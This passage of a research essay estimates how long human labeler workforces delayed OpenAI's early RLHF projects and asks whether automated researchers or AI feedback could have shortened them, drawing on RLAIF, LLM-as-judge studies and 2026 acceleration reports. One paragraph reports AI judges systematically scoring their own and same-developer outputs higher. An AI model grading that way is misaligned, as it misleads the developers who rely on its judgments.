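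Better labels in 2019 would mainly have saved the time spent learning how to run the workforce. The low estimate is two weeks, which covers little more than repeating the labeling. The middle estimate is eight weeks, about as long as the slow start in *BeaverTails*. The high estimate is 26 weeks, which attributes half the year to labels, in proportion to their share of the four changes. This division is crude, but nothing in the published accounts supports a finer one.

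### Work that went on at the same time

Hiring labelers did not always delay the researchers, because they usually had other work to finish. For the 2020 project, some colleagues pretrained the language models while others worked on the computing systems. For InstructGPT, Schulman worked mostly on the reinforcement learning software, much of which a programmer can write and test before any labels arrive.

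WebGPT shows the overlap most clearly. According to Schulman, the researchers began with trivia questions, which have known answers, so they could test whether the model searched the web successfully without asking labelers to compare answers. They moved to long answers only after this had worked. They could have hired labelers in the meantime, but there is no record of whether they did.

Projects could also draw on labelers from earlier ones. The book summarization project rehired many of the 2020 labelers, which must have shortened its setup. It is less clear that WebGPT benefited this way. Nakano and colleagues thank ten labelers by name, none of whom is among the 36 named in the 2020 paper. Both lists are incomplete, with 46 of WebGPT's labelers unnamed, but WebGPT probably started with mostly new people.

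The researchers carried over more reliably. Ouyang and Jeff Wu co-wrote the Reddit, book, WebGPT and InstructGPT papers, so each new project had someone who had already written instructions and settled disputes with labelers. That saves setup time, but it can also cause delays, since people answering labelers' questions on one project have less time for another.

### Low, middle and high estimates

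The table adds setup to labeling and then subtracts the overlap. The low estimate assumes that other necessary work covered three-quarters of the time, the middle estimate half, and the high estimate a quarter. These shares are guesses, and they matter as much as anything else in the calculation. All figures are in weeks, in the order low, middle, high:

| Project | Setup | Labeling | Added to the calendar |
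|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | Under 1, 2, 6 |
| Reddit summarization, 2020 | 3, 7, 12 | 3, 7.5, 15 | 1.5, 7, 20 |
| WebGPT | 2, 5, 9 | 4.5, 13, 25 | 2, 9, 26 |
| InstructGPT | 2, 5, 9 | 3, 13, 27 | 1, 9, 27 |

The figures for 2019 are the weakest, because OpenAI did not report how many people Scale used. They assume a short setup, since Scale already had labelers, and a few weeks in total for all the training runs. Rework after 2019 adds another 2, 8 or 26 weeks.

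For InstructGPT, the labeling figures include the demonstrations and the rankings kept for checking. The low case assumes 5 minutes per task and 40 hours a week, the middle case 10 minutes and 20 hours, and the high case 20 minutes and 20 hours. For WebGPT, the low case assumes the work was divided evenly among labelers, while the other two cases are based on the five busiest labelers.

WebGPT and InstructGPT were both under way in 2021, so their delays can't be added to get a total for OpenAI. The high cases are less likely than they may look, because each one combines a slow setup, slow labeling and little overlap.

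### Was the workforce on the critical path?

The researchers' choices are the best evidence that labeling time was a constraint. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput", and Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings "to speed up comparison collection". People don't usually redesign a task to save labeling time if labels are plentiful. Money may explain part of this, since every extra vote had to be paid for, but both groups mention speed.

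At the assumed pace of 8,640 comparisons a week, the four rounds of the 2020 dataset took about 1.2, 3.6, 0.6 and 2 weeks. During some of that time, the researchers would have been waiting for labels they needed to train the next reward model. Schulman said more generally on TalkRL that with human feedback "you're always in the business of building data sets". A laboratory can hire labelers early, but it can't collect comparisons of a model's outputs until that model exists.

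The comparisons may not have been essential. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. If so, a laboratory in a hurry could have skipped the slowest part of the labeling and released a model trained on demonstrations, as OpenAI did with the first InstructGPT. But the comparisons clearly improved the product, since labelers preferred the final model to one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. The comment is also about ChatGPT's effect on the world, which depended on much besides the quality of its answers, and somebody would still have had to write the good conversations.

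The stronger argument against the workforce as the main constraint is that the projects spent longer waiting for other things. Schulman recalled an early OpenAI project, World of Bits, that tried to have a program use a web browser by looking at the screen. He said it was "way too early", and OpenAI dropped the idea for a few years, until language models were good enough to work from a page's text. That wait was much longer than even 26 weeks of labeling.

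Work on InstructGPT had to wait for customers' prompts and for decisions inside OpenAI. Ouyang told Andresen's audience that the team put a lot more energy into the project only after seeing early "signs of life". The project also required research that labelers could not have sped up. The first models trained with reinforcement learning got worse at several standard language tests, so the researchers had to find a remedy, which was to mix some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

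About 83 weeks passed between the opening of the API and the announcement of InstructGPT. The workforce accounts for 9 of those weeks, or 11%, in the middle estimate and 27, or about a third, in the high estimate. The project was therefore probably waiting on labelers for part of that time, but most of its length had other causes.

The case is less clear for the 52 weeks between the 2019 and 2020 papers. Rework and the new workforce together account for 15 weeks in the middle estimate and 46 in the high one. The high estimate would leave only six weeks for everything else, which is hard to believe because the project also moved to much larger models. But even the middle estimate is 29% of the year, and more than half of those 15 weeks come from the labels that OpenAI had obtained quickly in 2019.

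## Could automated researchers have shortened it

If an automated researcher had done only the OpenAI researchers' share of the work, such as writing instructions and checking labels, it would probably have saved much of the time spent on rework after 2019 but left most of the wait for human labelers. If it had also done the labeling, it could have removed most of that wait, at least for summaries.

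Both cases are thought experiments about what took the time. They put a system roughly as capable as those of 2026 into laboratories that had nothing like it, so they can't show that anyone in 2020 missed an opportunity.

### If people still did the labeling

Much of the preparation could go only as fast as a few researchers could work. An automated researcher could write the labeling website in hours and answer every labeler's questions at once, day or night. Something similar has already happened among OpenAI's staff. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. It says some teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

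Earlier checking would have saved more time. In 2019 the researchers compared their own choices with the labelers' only after collecting the data. An automated researcher could have made this comparison on the first day, after a few hundred labels, and found that the labelers and the researchers wanted different things from a summary. It could also have replaced the gold tasks whenever the model's writing changed. The middle estimate for the rework that followed is eight weeks, so earlier checking would probably have saved the most time in the first hypothetical.

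The researchers' answer key was their own opinion of which summary was better, so an automated researcher that writes the key has to share that opinion. But if a laboratory trusts a system to judge 100 test items, it has little reason to hire people to judge the other 64,732. The first hypothetical therefore works only if human researchers keep writing the key, or if the laboratory trusts labelers more than the machine on this task.

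| Step | What sets its pace | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Researchers' time, and disputes with early labelers | Automated researchers |
| Labeling website | Programming | Automated researchers |
| Gold tasks, feedback, answers to questions | Researchers' time | Automated researchers |
| Labeling hours | Number of labelers | More hiring |
| Recruitment | Applicants' replies, contracts, spending limits | Little, beyond faster paperwork |
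| Learning the task | Practice | Quicker feedback, up to a point |
| Reading a post and two summaries | A person's reading speed | Nothing |
| Customers' prompts, for InstructGPT | How many people use the model | Admitting more customers |

Hiring more labelers would have made faster researchers more useful, and vice versa. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 labelers so that they could stay in close contact with them. Automated researchers could have done the same with 400. In the middle estimate, ten times as many labelers would cut InstructGPT's 13 weeks of labeling to 1.3 weeks.

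But a laboratory would have to find the 400 people first. DeepMind's first test for GopherCite passed 24 of 100 candidates, and at that rate the laboratory would have to test about 1,700. Each person it hired would do about 26 hours of work after a trial that might take several hours, and most would leave just as they were getting good at it.

The time labelers need to learn the task is harder to shorten. An automated researcher might have needed only days to find the design flaw that slowed *BeaverTails*, but the labelers also had to get used to 14 kinds of harm. Quick feedback helps them learn, but they still need to see many cases.

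InstructGPT's schedule also depended on how quickly customers wrote prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took from customers most of the prompts for which labelers ranked outputs, and all of the roughly 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A faster researcher couldn't have made customers write them sooner. But labelers seldom had to wait for a newly trained model, since most comparisons were between outputs of models trained only on demonstrations.

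### What a tenfold speed-up buys

Suppose a project takes 12 months, with 3 months of steps that run at human pace and 9 months of everything else. If automated researchers do everything else ten times faster, the 9 months become 0.9 and the project takes 3.9 months. In general:

calendar time = human-paced time + (other time / speed-up)

At a hundred times the speed, the project takes 3.09 months, and no further speedup can bring it below 3. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit on how much faster a program can run when only some of its steps can run in parallel.

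About 83 weeks passed between the opening of the API and the announcement of InstructGPT. In the middle estimate, the workforce added 9 of those weeks. Dividing the other 74 by ten gives 7.4, for a total of 16.4 weeks.

That total is too low because the 9 weeks exclude time when researchers had other work. Setting up the workforce and labeling took about 18 weeks, and 7.4 weeks of research is too short to cover 9 weeks of labeling. The project would take at least 18 weeks, and about 25 if nothing overlapped. Setup and labeling would take up at least 70% of the new schedule, although they added only 11% to the original one.

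Hiring 400 labelers as well would shorten the project to between 7 and 14 weeks, if OpenAI could find them all in the five weeks it is assumed to have needed for 40. Even these figures are optimistic about what automated researchers could do, because they include a tenfold speedup in customers' prompts, OpenAI's internal decisions and the training runs, along with everything else.

### If the automated researchers labeled too

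The 2020 summarization project is the strongest case for replacing labelers with a model. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers to stand in for them because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. A model that agreed with the researchers as often as the labelers did, on about three comparisons in four, would have been an adequate replacement by the project's own measure. At ten seconds per comparison, 100 copies would label the whole training set in under two hours.

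A model might be better suited than a person to one part of the task. Labelers had to interpret each summary before they saw the post. A laboratory could give one copy of a model only the summary and another copy the post, so the first copy would never see what the summary left out. It is less clear whether that copy would misread a summary in the same places as a person. A model trained on thousands of posts about weddings might correctly infer a missing detail, and so approve a summary that would puzzle most people.

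InstructGPT is a harder case because it was meant to do what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues include both explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. Under that definition, the researchers are no longer the authority on which responses are good, so agreement with them isn't enough to qualify a model as a labeler.

The labelers also had to guess what a customer meant by a prompt, because they couldn't ask. None of them were programmers, so on a prompt about database code, a capable model might well have guessed the customer's intention better.

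People provided an outside check. If one kind of system writes the answers, picks the best ones and then grades the finished model, an error common to all three steps never shows up. A laboratory could keep people for the final grading only. If 40 people made 1,000 comparisons between them at ten minutes each, each person would work about four hours, and InstructGPT's labeling hours would fall by 98%. But the laboratory would still have to recruit and teach the 40, so in the middle estimate the 18 weeks would fall to about 5. It could start those 5 weeks before the model was finished, since the graders wouldn't be needed until then.

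### The judges learned from labelers

A model that can judge answers well in 2026 got part of that ability from comparisons people made earlier. A scenario in which it replaces the labelers of 2020 therefore still depends on their work, and on that of many labelers who came after them.

This objection hardly matters for a single project. A laboratory that already has a good judge can use it without repeating the labelers' work, just as it can use a pretrained model without pretraining it again. But the objection is strong against the larger claim that the field as a whole could have skipped labelers, because somebody had to show the first models what a good answer was.

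It is unclear how much human judgment the first judge model needed, because nobody tried in 2020 to build a good one from almost no labels. A large enough model might have needed only a few hundred comparisons to become useful, since pretraining text contains many human opinions about writing, in reviews, arguments and edited drafts. In 2019, 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks, which used a far weaker model.

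Reusing old judgments can also spread the earlier labelers' biases. If they preferred long answers, a model trained on their choices can carry that preference into every later project, and the people who might have objected are no longer reviewing the outputs.

### What happened when models gave the feedback

At the end of the period, Anthropic used a model in place of labelers to judge harm, which was the most unpleasant part of the work and the easiest to write rules for. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) describes how the model chose the less harmful of two replies by following short written principles. Training on a model's comparisons instead of a labeler's is called AI feedback. The model supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harm, four times as many as Anthropic's labelers had made for its earlier assistant. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons on helpfulness, and the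 assistant that Anthropic started from had learned from human labels.

Google researchers came closer to testing the second hypothetical directly. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare summaries of Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 dataset. Its choices matched the human labels about 78% of the time. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from an imitation model 71% of the time, and they preferred summaries from a model trained on human feedback to the imitation model's 73% of the time. When they compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. The researchers estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

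This is good evidence that a model could have replaced most of the 2020 labelers if one had been available. But the evidence came three years later, from a more capable model, on a task that OpenAI had already defined and cleaned up. The researchers also relied on people to check whether the substitute worked.

On open-ended questions, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 and human judges picked the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. But with the default prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A laboratory can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders and discarding verdicts that change.

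Favoritism is harder to remove. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave higher scores to their own outputs, and that some also favored models from the same developer. This is a problem for a laboratory that wants to improve a model using the model's own judgments, because a consistent preference for its own style, unlike random mistakes, teaches the next model more of that style.

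*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and model judges. People verified a small core of comparisons, and models used those as a guide for sorting tens of millions more. In OpenAI's similar arrangement in 2020, researchers made a few hundred core judgments and labelers, rather than models, made thousands more.

By 2026, AI judges were being used to measure AI research itself. OpenAI used one to decide whether its coding agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks where the actual outcome could be determined. Summaries and conversations rarely have an outcome that can be checked this way.

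### Recruiting people by machine

Automation can also speed up hiring. The vendor Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants. Such a system can interview thousands of people on the day they apply, so the 1,700 candidates in the earlier example would no longer take up weeks of somebody's time.

The best test of such interviews comes from customer service hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants in the Philippines to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and more of them were still in the job a month later. Labeling needs different skills, but OpenAI hired many labelers in the Philippines for similarly careful, repetitive work, so the result probably applies in part to hiring labelers.

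Faster interviews would have shortened the projects of 2019 to 2022 only modestly. OpenAI's tests consisted mainly of sample work, and a program could already have marked much of it. In *BeaverTails*, the slow weeks came after hiring. An AI interviewer also can't make candidates available sooner or sign the contract for the other party.

### Laboratories were still hiring in 2026

OpenAI, a laboratory with some of the best models, was still paying people to help train them in 2026, which suggests that AI feedback could not replace people entirely. Business Insider reported that April on OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, in which people write realistic tasks from their own occupations for training ChatGPT. The project is far larger than any of OpenAI's early ones. Digital Today's summary of the report puts the number of freelancers at about 3,000 to 4,000, or 75 to 100 times the size of the InstructGPT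 team. The vendor Handshake AI recruits them, and beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* quotes the pay as at least $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, ten hours of work a week from every freelancer would cost between $1.5 million and $2 million a week.

The freelancers mainly write requests rather than choose between two outputs. They invent a persona from their own experience, such as a pilot or a soil scientist, then write the request as they would to a colleague, with background, reference files and a description of what they want back. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a related request to contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from past jobs, each paired with the instruction that led to it.

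This hiring supports both sides a little. OpenAI evidently still needed something its models couldn't supply, and it was willing to pay well for it. But it was mostly buying knowledge of how particular jobs are done, which is consistent with models having taken over a good share of the ordinary comparisons while people supply what models don't know yet. The report also dates from April, before OpenAI's agents reached the success rates they had by the autumn.

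People also set the pace of the new work. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), two reviewers at Handshake check each submission, and then OpenAI checks it a third time. If each review waits a day in a queue, a task takes at least three days to reach training, however many freelancers OpenAI hires.

### Measured speed-ups in 2026

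The most thorough measurement of AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included.

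If progress doubled in pace, researchers' own work probably sped up much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through better methods and more computing power, and AI assistance mainly helps with the methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding a method takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

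The tenfold speed-up in the 12-month example is therefore plausible. But according to Cotra, it gave Anthropic only a doubling, because the other inputs did not grow to match.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the doubling to credit to AI. When researchers get faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing for experiments, and he argues that counting the extra computing separately brings AI's share below half. If he is right, faster researchers accomplish less without more computing than the headline figure implies, and computing was the scarce input they needed in 2026.

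OpenAI's figures describe tasks instead of overall progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also differed greatly by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Preparing a labeling project also involves different kinds of work. An agent could watch incoming labels for a drop in quality much as it monitors a training run, but deciding what to ask of labelers is very different from both monitoring and writing serving code.

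Neither company's evidence includes much about human data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which includes training metrics, computing, benchmark scores, forecasts and staff interviews. Labelers and purchased data aren't on the list, although it may be incomplete. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, which is where a shortage of human data would have come up.

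OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has headings on agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments, but none on labelers. The September post divides research into six phases, one of which is building "code and datasets", so time spent waiting for data from people would not be counted separately.

One indirect clue is that METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which a program can check. Progress on these tasks can double without more human labels. This suggests that laboratories have found a lot of improvement where they don't have to wait for labelers, but it doesn't show whether work that needs labelers has become faster.

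Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At the assumed wage of $15 an hour, labeling the whole 2020 training set would have cost as much in wages as one to seven days of such use. A laboratory with that kind of budget wouldn't ask for one vote per comparison to save on wages, but it might to save time.

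### The dispute over human-paced limits

Some forecasters expect automated research to compress many years of progress into months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) attributes this prediction to some economic models and notes that considerable disagreement remains. Much of the disagreement is about what happens when one necessary step does not speed up.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They are writing about society, not about how laboratories collect labels, and they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also treat a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis, and ask how drug testing could become faster.

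Still, the argument also applies to labeling. A labeler who learns a task over several weeks resembles a patient in a trial, in that more intelligence elsewhere doesn't shorten the time required. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. In the InstructGPT calculation, a single tenfold speed-up of the other work raises the labeling workforce's share of the calendar time from a ninth to more than half.

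Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which may matter more here. In their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Laboratories collect preference labels for tasks without checkable answers, so if models are weakest at judging quality when answers can't be checked, they are weakest at the work the labelers did.

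The opposite argument is that researchers with time to think can usually find a way around a bottleneck. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, made this argument about computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If researchers can think much more about each experiment, they can run smaller ones, stop failures sooner and learn more from each result. And if several routes lead to better AI, only one has to avoid the bottleneck. The same reasoning applies to labels, since automated researchers could pick the most informative comparisons, reuse old ones, or choose problems that a program can grade.

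The two positions correspond to different formulas. The first keeps the human-paced 3 months fixed. The second lets faster research make up for scarce human input, by raising the speed-up to the power 0.75, the share of the 12 months that isn't human-paced. Cotra and Tadepalli use formulas of this second kind for labor and computing, with weights nearer to one half. Applying it to labelers is only an illustration:

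| Researchers' speed-up | Human-paced steps stay fixed | Research can substitute for them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 times | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 100 times | 3.1 months | 0.4 months |

The formulas give nearly the same result at a twofold speed-up, so experience with modest speed-ups won't show which is right. At a hundredfold speed-up, their results differ by a factor of eight. The 0.4 months in the last row, about 12 days, is achievable if a model supplies the labels but unrealistic if every labeler has to sign a contract and learn the task.

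Preference labels seem to have been easier to substitute for than the comparison with clinical trials would suggest. Reward models, rankings and a first version of InstructGPT trained without comparisons all reduced the time researchers spent waiting for labelers. Human researchers, working at ordinary speed, found these shortcuts mostly because labels were slow or expensive. Automated researchers under the same pressure would presumably have found more.

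None of the shortcuts removed the need for researchers to make the first judgments themselves. Stiennon and colleagues had to compare summaries before they knew what to ask of labelers. An automated researcher could have shown them the hard cases on the first morning, but they would still have had to read those cases themselves.
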